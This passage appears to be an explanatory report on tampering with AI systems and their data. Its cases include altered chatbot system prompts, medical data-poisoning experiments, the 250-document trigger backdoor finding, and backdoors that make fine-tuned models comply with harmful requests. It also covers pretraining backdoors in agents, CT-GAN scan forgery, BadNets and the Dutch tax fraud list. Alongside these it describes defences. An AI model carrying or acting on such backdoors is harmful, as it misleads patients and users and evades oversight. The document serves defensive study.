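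It is also unclear whether McKinsey had agreed to the test. The firm had a public policy inviting researchers to report security flaws, and CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because of it. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered the policy explicit authorisation. Kiledjian replies that such a policy doesn't automatically permit someone to explore a live database, and that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli. He also thought nine days was too short for a full investigation before publication, though Price says that McKinsey's staff corrected the article and agreed to the publication date.

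The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists the case as an incident because CodeWall reported actual access to a live system. That classification is fair for the access but not for the rewriting of prompts, which CodeWall did not demonstrate.

### Noticing a changed prompt

The May change to Grok was easy to notice because the chatbot answered a question about baseball by discussing South Africa. The February change is a better guide to what might have happened at McKinsey. It made Grok leave out certain sources, and an answer with something missing can look normal. Users caught the change because they could read the prompt.

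Consultants using Lilli would have had less evidence of tampering than Grok's users did. No tampering with Lilli's instructions is known, but if an intruder had added a line to play down one supplier's risks, the answers would still have been fluent and cited the firm's own research. A client might have signed a bad contract because of them. A colleague might have questioned the advice before it reached the client, but consultants work on confidential projects and seldom see each other's answers, whereas the public can compare screenshots of Grok's replies within minutes.

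The most useful check in these cases is one that could also have exposed altered software at ByteDance, a regular comparison with an approved copy. Other checks would have covered only some of the changes:

| Check | Grok, February and May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Lilli, if an intruder had rewritten a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that the software enforces | Would have stopped both | Probably not, since xAI released the update itself | No, a direct change to the database avoids the approval step |
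| Tests before release | No, if the employee could skip them too | Yes, if they included hostile threads | No, because there is no release |
| Comparison with an approved copy | Would have revealed both | Yes, if nobody had approved the old lines | Yes, if the intruder could not change the copy |

The comparison has to cover everything the model receives, including text that other parts of the software add. The prompt that xAI published in July left out such text. Even a complete comparison cannot show whether an approved prompt is good.

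In Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), Jon Iwry, a fellow at the school's Accountable AI Lab, recommends keeping earlier versions of prompts, checking them for tampering and recording every edit. He also says that after a breach, companies should ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour. McKinsey's statement does not mention Lilli's prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether its investigators asked this.

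## False medical information in training data

False information in training data is harder to undo than an altered system prompt, which does no further damage once somebody restores the original. Training spreads the false information across the model's weights, so the owner may have to retrain the model to remove it. Language models, which chatbots are built on, learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers copy most of these documents from the open web, and there are too many for anyone to read. If enough of them contain the same false claim about a vaccine, the model may repeat it to a patient.

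### The experiment at New York University

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested how much false text this takes and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an entry in AHRQ PSNet, a US government listing of patient-safety research, describes the attack as simulated, meaning that the researchers altered their own copy of the data.

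A research team tested the effect of false medical articles on language models trained on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used. The Pile includes medical research papers, but about 27% of the medical concepts in it come from web sources with no moderator, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. According to TechSpot, the team chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and found more than 14 million references to them in The Pile. The team used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write convincing false articles, replaced either 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with them, and trained models on the result. The models gave more false answers on the chosen topics and also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the team had not altered.

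The researchers then looked for the smallest dose that still had an effect. The figure that made the study famous, 0.001% of the training data, comes from a test with false information about vaccines. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the numbers behind it. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this test used 100 billion of them:

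100,000,000,000 tokens × 0.001% = 1,000,000 tokens

1,000,000 tokens ÷ 2,000 articles = 500 tokens per article

The false text amounted to 2,000 short articles, or about 1,500 pages, which cost $5 to generate. Meta trained LLaMA 2 on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the researchers used, so the same share of false text would be 40,000 articles. The researchers projected that these would cost under $100 to generate. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, wrote in its summary that the team had injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This is misleading, since only OpenAI could change GPT-4's training data.

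Replacing 0.001% of the training data with false medical information raised harmful content by 4.8%. Artsi and colleagues specify that the test used adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers. The 4.8% could be a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. If 10% of an ordinary model's answers were harmful, the first would bring that to 14.8% and the second to about 10.5%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this level of replacement contained incorrect information, but models trained on clean data also make medical mistakes, so their error rate is needed to judge how much the false data contributed.

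The statistical evidence at the lowest dose is not especially strong either. The physician Carew, who reviewed the study for other doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the false articles had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 26 experiments. He also objects that the team tested only one dataset. The result is still plausible, particularly as higher doses also did damage, but it does not justify the claim in Tangermann's headline that the "whole thing becomes compromised".

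More worryingly, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers rely on to compare models. This is probably because a benchmark covers medicine broadly, so few of its questions touch the subject the attacker chose. Neither adjusting the prompts nor further training on following instructions repaired the models.

### A filter for the answers

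Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of what it has learned. Their filter uses a knowledge graph, a database of accepted medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and flags any statement that the graph does not support. The filter works the same way whether a falsehood came from an attacker, an outdated textbook or the model itself. According to NYU Langone, it runs on ordinary computers, works with any model and checks answers almost as fast as the model writes them.

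In the team's test, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but 18.7% of its warnings were false alarms.

The share of false alarms would probably be much higher in a hospital than in a test, because harmful passages should be rarer there. If half of the test passages were harmful, to take an illustrative figure, the filter must have flagged about 21% of the sound ones. At that rate, if only one passage in 100 were harmful in everyday use, about 96 of every 100 warnings would be false, and doctors would soon stop reading them. The filter also needs protection, because someone who can edit the knowledge graph can add a false relationship to it.

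### Why a fixed number of documents matters

Alber and colleagues measured the false text they added as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are fairly safe, because an attacker has to write more text as datasets grow. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption for backdoors.

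Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger models received more training text, at a standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and some smaller ones received half or double that. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

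The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents the attack would have needed if they had to make up the same share of the training data as for the smallest model.

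| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

So a developer cannot dilute this kind of backdoor by collecting more clean text. A bigger dataset helps the attacker, because it draws on more sources where they could plant the 250 documents.

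Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The trigger probably matters too, because it hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't change what the model learns to write after it. False claims about vaccines, by contrast, compete with many true ones, so the fixed count may not apply to the kind of poisoning that Alber and colleagues studied. They projected 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 by assuming that the poisoned share of the training data matters. If a fixed count applied, the original 2,000 would be enough.

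A later experiment suggests that the share of planted text in the training data does matter for claims and opinions. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor; one pair was Pfizer and Moderna. They kept the share constant as they increased the size of the model and its dataset, so the amount of planted text grew too. Before any further training, the effect on the models stayed roughly the same. If only the amount mattered, the effect should have grown. However, the largest model had just 1.3 billion parameters, and the experiment tested preferences between companies rather than medical facts.

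### What the gibberish test leaves open

The Anthropic team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, even before a model has had further training. Gibberish is also easy to notice, so no doctor would follow advice from a chatbot that suddenly produces random characters, whereas a model that doubles the dose of one drug could do real harm. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant such a specific error. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

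The team also tested a more dangerous behaviour during fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses a much smaller set of selected examples. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests. With enough poisoned examples in the set, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with such requests whenever the trigger was present. For Llama 3.1, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

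They did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the later stages. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset and used only clean data after that. The finished models were agents that could run commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor was meant to make them run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt. When the trigger was ordinary text, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A rarer trigger worked on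 only 10.5% of the prompts even in the largest model.

The backdoor did not show up in general ability tests, where the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and a clean one 58.3%. It still worked some of the time when the team cut the poisoned text to 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 in the Anthropic study, but all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the results cannot show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data was decisive.

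Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for planted opinions. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about 11 times its size kept less than 15%. The trigger may again explain the difference, since fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can correct a bias that affects ordinary answers but rarely changes the response to a phrase that nobody uses. Medical misinformation seems closer to a planted opinion than to a backdoor. Yet further training did not help in the New York experiment, so it would be rash to assume that larger models lose false medical claims on their own.

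### How much access each attack needs

Someone who publishes false articles online does not need access to a developer's computers at all, only for the developer to collect the pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often that would happen with comments on other people's websites. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages, so they did not post anything. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for quality and language:

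3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. This probably understates the work, because their comments averaged fewer than 40 words. 250 of them would contain perhaps 12,500 tokens, about a thirtieth of the poisoned text in the Anthropic study. In defending its decision to publish the results, Anthropic similarly argues that attackers already struggled more to get their text into a dataset than to write enough of it.

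Hospital records are not on the open web, so an attacker needs an insider or a breach. The insider doesn't need special privileges. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who add to training data as part of their job. In one of their scenarios, an insider adds 250 false images to a collection of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in particular groups of patients. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and longer where privacy rules prevent hospitals from comparing patients' records. These estimates are informed guesses, since nobody has timed the discovery of such an attack.

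Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted incorrect medical facts into a model by altering 1.1% of its weights, without changing the training data, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. The attack requires write access to the model file, or a victim who downloads the altered copy.

False information can also mislead a model without being in its training data. For Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers sent more than a million prompts to nine leading language models and found that the models could repeat false claims placed in realistic hospital notes. Anyone who can write in a patient's notes could cause this, including a doctor who makes a mistake. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) examines how attackers can target the documents that a medical system looks up as it answers. Clinical guidance in *Embracing Large Language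 Models for Medical Applications, Part II* rates hidden instructions in such documents as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems right for most hospitals, because they look up documents every day and rarely train a language model.

None of these studies reports a patient harmed by deliberately poisoned training data. Abtahi and colleagues call their scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong answer from a poisoned model looks like any other wrong answer, and few hospitals could trace it to the data.

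### Which controls help

Ideally, developers would remove false documents before training, but this is difficult because the documents can closely resemble genuine ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security and language models, describes prevention at this scale as an open problem. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) presents a form of poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data.

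Another approach is to have a second language model rewrite the training text. The method in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) gives that model relevant examples known to be safe, so it doesn't have to rely on its own judgement of what is malicious. When Graf and colleagues tested a different kind of rewriting, it removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. Unlike a string of nonsense, a fluent false sentence about a vaccine has no obvious flaw for the rewriter to correct.

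The more ordinary controls depend on the attacker's route. A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and which models were trained on it. A checksum is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Held-back tests are questions or cases that the training data's suppliers cannot see or change.

| Control | False pages on the open web | False records from a hospital insider | Tampering with a stored dataset |
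|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Help the developer remove everything from a bad source | Show who entered each record | Show which models learned from the altered copy |
| Write permissions | No help, because the attacker writes on other people's sites | Limit which records one person can change | Stop anyone without permission |
| Checksums | Reveal pages that changed after the developer selected them | Reveal later edits, but not entries that were false from the start | Reveal any change, if the attacker cannot replace the checksums too |
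| Held-back tests | Help if they cover the falsified subject | Help if somebody else labelled the cases | Help if they cover the altered material |

Checksums can help detect tampering in web data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could buy addresses on such a list and put their own text there. A checksum taken when the list was made would reveal the replaced text, though it would also flag every page that had changed for innocent reasons.

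For a hospital that trains on its own records, write permissions and provenance tracking are the best place to start. Write permissions can prevent a technician from changing thousands of other people's labels, and provenance tracking helps the hospital identify which records to recheck if it becomes suspicious. Neither can stop a technician from entering a false label on a scan they are supposed to label. A second radiologist who independently labels a random sample would catch widespread falsification but could easily miss 250 false labels in a million images, since checking 1,000 at random would turn up a false one only about 22% of the time.

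The five medical benchmarks in the New York experiment were too broad to detect the poison, so held-back tests have to be specific. A developer worried about vaccine misinformation should ask the model many questions about vaccines and compare its answers with those of earlier models. This will not find a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger. A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to rely on such tests, a filter on the model's answers, and clinicians who check the answers.

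## Altered scans and hijacked machines: the evidence on physical harm

A clinician who checks a poisoned chatbot's advice against a patient's scan assumes that the scan is genuine. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption for lung cancer. With a hospital's permission, they broke into its scan network. They also wrote software that adds tumours to scans or removes them, and measured how often the altered scans deceived radiologists.

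### The break-in and the software

A CT scanner builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays of many thin slices of the body. Its workstation sends the image over the hospital network to an archive, where radiologists open it. The researchers waited one night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, then found the scanner room and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the workstation and the network. They hid the computer under a floor panel and could operate it over Wi-Fi from the waiting room.

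The researchers scanned a medical dummy to see what data passed through the device. The workstation sent the scan to a web viewer without encryption. It also sent the scan to the archive using an encryption protocol, but to the researchers' surprise, the contents were still readable. Within 10 minutes the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

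The tampering software uses pairs of neural networks trained together. One fills in a missing piece of a scan, and the other is trained to distinguish the result from a real scan, which helps the first produce better forgeries. The team trained one pair on lung nodules (small round growths) 10 to 16 millimetres across, a size that suggests cancer, and another on harmless nodules under 3 millimetres. The examples came from 888 scans that anyone can download, and each pair took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

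The finished software then works in four steps:

1. It chooses a place in the lung and cuts out a small cube of the scan.
2. It blanks the centre of the cube.
3. The trained network fills the gap with a tumour or with healthy-looking tissue that fits the surroundings.
4. The software adds noise to match the grain of the original and pastes the cube back.

All this takes milliseconds and needs no human, so it could happen between the scan and the diagnosis. Pasting in a ready-made picture of a tumour works much less well. When the team tried it, a radiologist recognised all ten forgeries but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

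### How often the radiologists were wrong

Three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, read 80 lung scans from the public collection without knowing the purpose of the exercise. The team had added cancer to 30 of the scans, removed it from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. An AI screening tool that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 also analysed the scans. The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered.

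| Share of altered scans misdiagnosed | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| AI screening tool | 100% | 100% |

*CT-GAN* reports these figures inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives 70% and 90% for the readings after the warning, probably because it counts the AI tool there as a fourth reader. Its detailed counts for removed cancers in the first trial are also lower, at 81 of 90 readings by the radiologists (90%) and 26 of 30 by the AI tool (87%). By any of these figures, most forgeries that removed a cancer succeeded.

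The effect of the warning is less certain than it looks in the table. The second trial had only five scans with added cancer and five with removed cancer, so each percentage after the warning is based on 15 readings. The fall from 99% to 60% for added cancers is too large to be chance. But a single reading changes a percentage by nearly seven points, so the warning may have made no difference to removed cancers. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a doctor so likely to be mistaken would often not report a suspicion.

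The radiologists thought that a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. A biopsy would probably show that an added tumour was fake, but only after the patient had gone through the procedure and the fear. Erasing a real tumour from a scan is more dangerous, because a patient whose scan looks clear may get no further tests. In a hospital, an earlier scan or another doctor's findings might contradict the altered image. The study demonstrated the break-in with a dummy and, separately, the deception with public scans, so no altered image affected anyone's treatment.

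### Detecting altered scans since 2019

In 2019, an attacker had to train a network on medical scans to alter a scan, but now a written request to an image editor may be enough. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) took real chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina and used ten editing models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-Image and Nano-Banana, to make 30,000 images with disease added and 30,000 with disease removed.

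Radiologists still cannot reliably detect fake scans. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists from six countries. When they were not told that some of the X-rays came from ChatGPT, 41% noticed. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. More experienced radiologists did no better.

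The AI had generated those X-rays from scratch, whereas an attacker would more likely alter a real one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They used two image models to produce diseased chest X-rays, sometimes from text alone and sometimes from text plus a healthy person's real X-ray. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, spotted 56% of those made from text alone but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray. They also mistook 7.6% of the genuine X-rays for fakes.

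Software may detect fake medical images better than people can. The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts on images from twelve medical image generators. But detectors learn the traces that particular programs leave, and an attacker can use a program that was not covered in training. *HexMIL* (2026) therefore trains its detector on CT scans altered by one kind of generator and tests it on scans altered by others. It also reports that general-purpose detectors, which had not been trained on medical data, did poorly at finding the altered regions. The detector built by Chen and colleagues marks the suspicious area before classifying the image, so that a doctor can check it. They report a 7.65% gain in accuracy over strong alternatives.

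A digital signature from the scanner reveals any later change to the image, however convincing the result looks. The standard format for medical images already allowed for signatures in 2019, and some suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use one. In 2026, RSNA was still recommending signing images at capture. Signatures help only if the radiologist's viewing software checks them, and they cannot reveal changes an intruder made before the scanner signed the image.

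### Imaging servers left open

The Israeli team had to enter the building, but some hospitals and clinics leave their imaging servers reachable from the internet. These servers use DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 reachable servers in a quick search in 2019.

Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, made a more careful count. In January 2026 they scanned the internet and received DICOM replies from 6,646 addresses. They discarded 2,625 as probable false signals, such as decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers. Of the remaining 4,021, 3,979 (99%) accepted a stranger's connection without a login, and none of these used encryption. The DICOM standard makes logins optional, and many products arrive with them switched off.

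For ethical reasons, the researchers sent only a greeting and a test message and did not try to read or change any records, so they did not confirm that the servers would allow either. They presume that most would allow both, because the software seldom distinguishes between harmless and dangerous commands once it has accepted a connection. An attacker could, for example, use the standard's ordinary command for storing an image to add a forged scan to the server.

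Other counts vary with the method. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 1,780 DICOM services with login flaws in October 2025, as well as 903 services with such flaws that use HL7, a protocol for patient records and medication doses. According to HIPAA Journal, the security company TrendAI counted 3,627 exposed imaging servers, a third of them in the United States. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* reported more than 30 in the United Kingdom.

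Strangers look for these servers. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy for nine months and recorded 3,425 DICOM requests. Most only checked whether the server was there, but 12% were searches for records. Some visitors were companies that routinely map the internet, and the researchers could not identify others. Telling the owners has achieved little so far. After Yaben and colleagues notified those responsible, fewer than 5% of the changes they recorded made a service safer, and normal turnover might explain even those.

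An open server exposes images but doesn't give control of the scanner, because DICOM has no commands for operating one remotely. The Israeli software also leaves the scanner working normally and changes the image afterwards. Accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing from the US health department (HHS), wrongly says that the software can tamper with scanning equipment.

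### A backdoor in traffic-sign recognition

A radiologist reviews a scan before treatment, but a self-driving car may act directly on what its model recognises. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how someone who trains a model for a customer could exploit this. They took 8,612 images of American traffic signs and added copies of some of them with a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. In one version of the attack, they labelled every stop sign that had this picture as a speed-limit sign, then trained the model as usual.

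They tried three pictures as triggers. In the table, an honestly trained model serves as the comparison.

| Model | Ordinary signs recognised, average | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor, bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor, flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three models. Testing each type of sign separately might have raised doubts about one, because the model with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the untampered model. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, and a tampered model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

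The backdoor partly survived retraining. When the team retrained the last layers of a backdoored model for American signs on clean images of Swedish signs, the model recognised 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, slightly more than a model without the backdoor. With the trigger present, this fell to 61.6%, and to 45.1% when the attacker had strengthened the backdoor beforehand. So a company that adapts a downloaded model can end up with a backdoor that someone else planted.

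The experiment tested image recognition and involved no vehicle. A real car might also rely on a map or the behaviour of other traffic. Researchers have since tried the idea on robots. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who planted a backdoor in an AI model and set it off with a secret code word.

### Robots that strangers could control

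The security flaws that researchers reported in commercial robots in 2026 are mostly simpler, and an attacker can use them without touching the AI. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two in the Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. One let a person run programs on the robot with full administrator rights and no login. The other let an attacker alter ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app. Laflamme and a colleague found the flaws on a robot they had bought for the purpose.

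In August, Laflamme published a similar finding about Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control without pairing a device or entering a password. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that two separate routes led to full control and that nobody had verified which software versions closed them. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* also lists robot vacuum cleaners that could command each other and a military-style robot dog with an open administration page, but considers the practical risk to most British households small.

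An intruder who takes over a machine's controls decides what it does, but must stay connected or leave a program behind. The owner can end this attack by closing the flaw and reinstalling the software. If someone has instead put a backdoor in the machine's model, it can cause an accident with no intruder present, because the machine misjudges what it sees even if the owner is in control and every password is secure. Reinstalling doesn't help if the official copy contains the backdoor. Taking over the controls can also lead to tampering with the model, since somebody with administrator rights on a robot could replace a model stored there.

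### Whether anyone has been hurt

These experiments, internet scans and flaw reports document no injury from a tampered model or dataset. Brüggemann and colleagues mention that an attacker could endanger patients by altering medication doses, but they don't report that this has happened. Chen and colleagues call the manipulation of scans "not merely hypothetical", but they then list possible uses, such as insurance fraud, without citing an actual case.

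That is weak evidence that no injury has happened, because none of this work looked for one. An injury would more likely appear in hospital investigations, regulators' recall notices or catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, but tampering would be recorded as the cause only if somebody recognised it. Attacks that shut systems down are much easier to recognise. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Yaben and colleagues cite such attacks in 2024 that forced American hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances. Those attacks endangered patients by making systems unavailable, without changing any model.

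Tampering with a scan, like poisoning a chatbot's training data, causes errors that look like honest mistakes. Even in untouched scans, the radiologists in the Israeli study missed 9 of 69 chances (13%) to spot a genuine nodule. If software removes a tumour from a scan and the patient returns a year later with advanced cancer, an investigator who opens the old scan sees the altered version and may conclude that the tumour was not yet visible. If another image seems to show the tumour, the radiologist is the obvious person to blame. If software adds a fake tumour and a biopsy fails to confirm it, the error looks like an ordinary false alarm.

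Sabotage of a machine could also be mistaken for an accidental failure. The untampered model in *BadNets* failed on about 10% of ordinary stop signs, so a crash at a stop sign with a sticker on it would not by itself suggest sabotage. Investigators might blame the sticker or the model's general quality. If a robot injures someone after an intruder takes it over, the takeover might leave a record of the connection, unless the intruder deleted it.

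To tell tampering from error, an investigator needs something the attacker could not change. This could be a signed original for a scan, or a trusted copy of the model and a log kept on another machine for a vehicle or robot.

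## The Dutch tax authority's fraud list and discrimination

The logs for the Dutch tax authority's fraud list did not show who had changed which entry, so investigators could hardly have told sabotage from ordinary mistakes. No outsider is known to have altered the list. Even without tampering, it harmed people because officials used it in decisions about their taxes, benefits and debts.

The case involves an ordinary database and a self-learning model. The database was the fraud list, called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"), which the tax authority used from November 2013 to February 2020. The model estimated which applications for childcare benefit were likely to contain errors. In November 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million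 over the use of nationality in childcare benefit. It fined the minister another €3.7 million in April 2022 over the list. The minister accepted the findings both times.

### What the list contained

The list held 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people and some 30,000 business owners, according to the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' investigation report, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). Of these people, 1,782 were children when staff entered them. Some entries recorded proven fraud. Others were anonymous tips, police reports, requests for information from other public bodies, or tax returns that automatic selection rules had picked out for review.

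Staff recorded tips without first checking them. One employee told the regulator that if someone wrote in about a neighbour's big car, nine times out of ten staff did not believe the tip but registered it anyway.

The entry form for suspicious returns and applications had a box marked "fraud". For a time, staff in two departments ticked it before anyone had established fraud. When they imported returns in bulk, they ticked it for every return. An employee explained that about 80% of the returns they handled needed correcting, and that they had assumed nobody would do anything with the tick. By that figure, about one return in five needed no correction, and a wrong deduction isn't necessarily fraud.

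The number of wrong entries is uncertain. The regulator's investigators wrote of "some cases" in which people got the label without proper research. *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), refers to "many cases", and the Dutch regulator's chairman said "often" (quoted in Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)). The fraud box was ticked in 46.9% of the 386,475 entries made with that form, or about 181,000, but some of the people in those entries had committed fraud.

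Old suspicions also stayed on the list. When an investigation cleared someone, staff usually did not record the result. The software had no function for permanently erasing an entry, and the tax authority deleted nothing until the day it switched the list off. That day, it removed 52% of the entries because they were too old.

### Who could read and change it

On the first day, 160 employees had access to the list. By May 2019 more than 5,000 did, because the tax authority had included access in the standard permissions for entire job categories. Managers then checked who needed it and cut the number to about 1,300, which means some 3,700 people had access they did not need for their work.

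Even this cut did little to restrict access. The tax authority changed the list's internal web address from "fsv" to "fsv2" and sent the new address to selected staff, but it never withdrew the old permissions, and the list did not ask for a password of its own. When the list closed in February 2020, 5,123 employees still had active permissions and could have got in by learning or guessing the new address.

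Staff in several roles could also copy 20,000 to 30,000 entries at a time into a spreadsheet, and no rules limited this. An employee once exported all the benefits entries from 2016 to 2020 so that an analyst who had no access to the list could search them. The logs showed who had opened which screen and when, but not which entries that person had read, changed or exported. Administrators looked at the logs only when something broke.

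### From an entry to a refusal

An entry could hurt someone who had done nothing wrong, in steps like these:

1. A selection rule picks out a tax return because of unusual deductions, and an employee imports it into the list with the fraud box ticked.
2. A colleague examines the return and finds it correct, but does not record this on the list.
3. Someone later sends in a tip about the same person. The software reports that the person is already on the list, which the tax authority's own guidance treated as a possible reason to investigate.
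4. The person falls behind on repaying a benefit and asks to pay in instalments. The tax authority refuses automatically because of the entry.

The regulator confirmed such automatic refusals of both payment plans and debt settlements. An entry could also lead to closer checks, after which officials might correct a tax return to the person's disadvantage or reject an application for housing, health or childcare benefit. Some front-desk staff could see that a person was on the list, but not whether the reason was a conviction or a report from a neighbour with a grudge.

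People could not challenge an entry they did not know about. Letters asking for more evidence did not mention the list, and the tax authority did not disclose an entry even to people who formally asked to see their data. Not everyone on the list suffered consequences. When the regulator imposed the fine, outside researchers were still trying to establish how many people had.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the regulator's decision on the list, also describes how officials chose whom to suspect. Instructions and other documents gave foreign nationality, such as Turkish or Moroccan, as a reason for further tax checks. Other warning signs were gifts to mosques, and high deductions for medicine by people whose surnames ended in "-ić", a common ending in the former Yugoslavia. The regulator found no reasonable and objective justification for any of this.

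### The childcare benefit model

Dutch parents can claim back part of the cost of childcare, which many could not otherwise afford. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to decide which claims its staff should check. According to the earlier decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the model scored all new and changed applications each month using dozens of indicators, such as the number of children. Staff then examined the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand.

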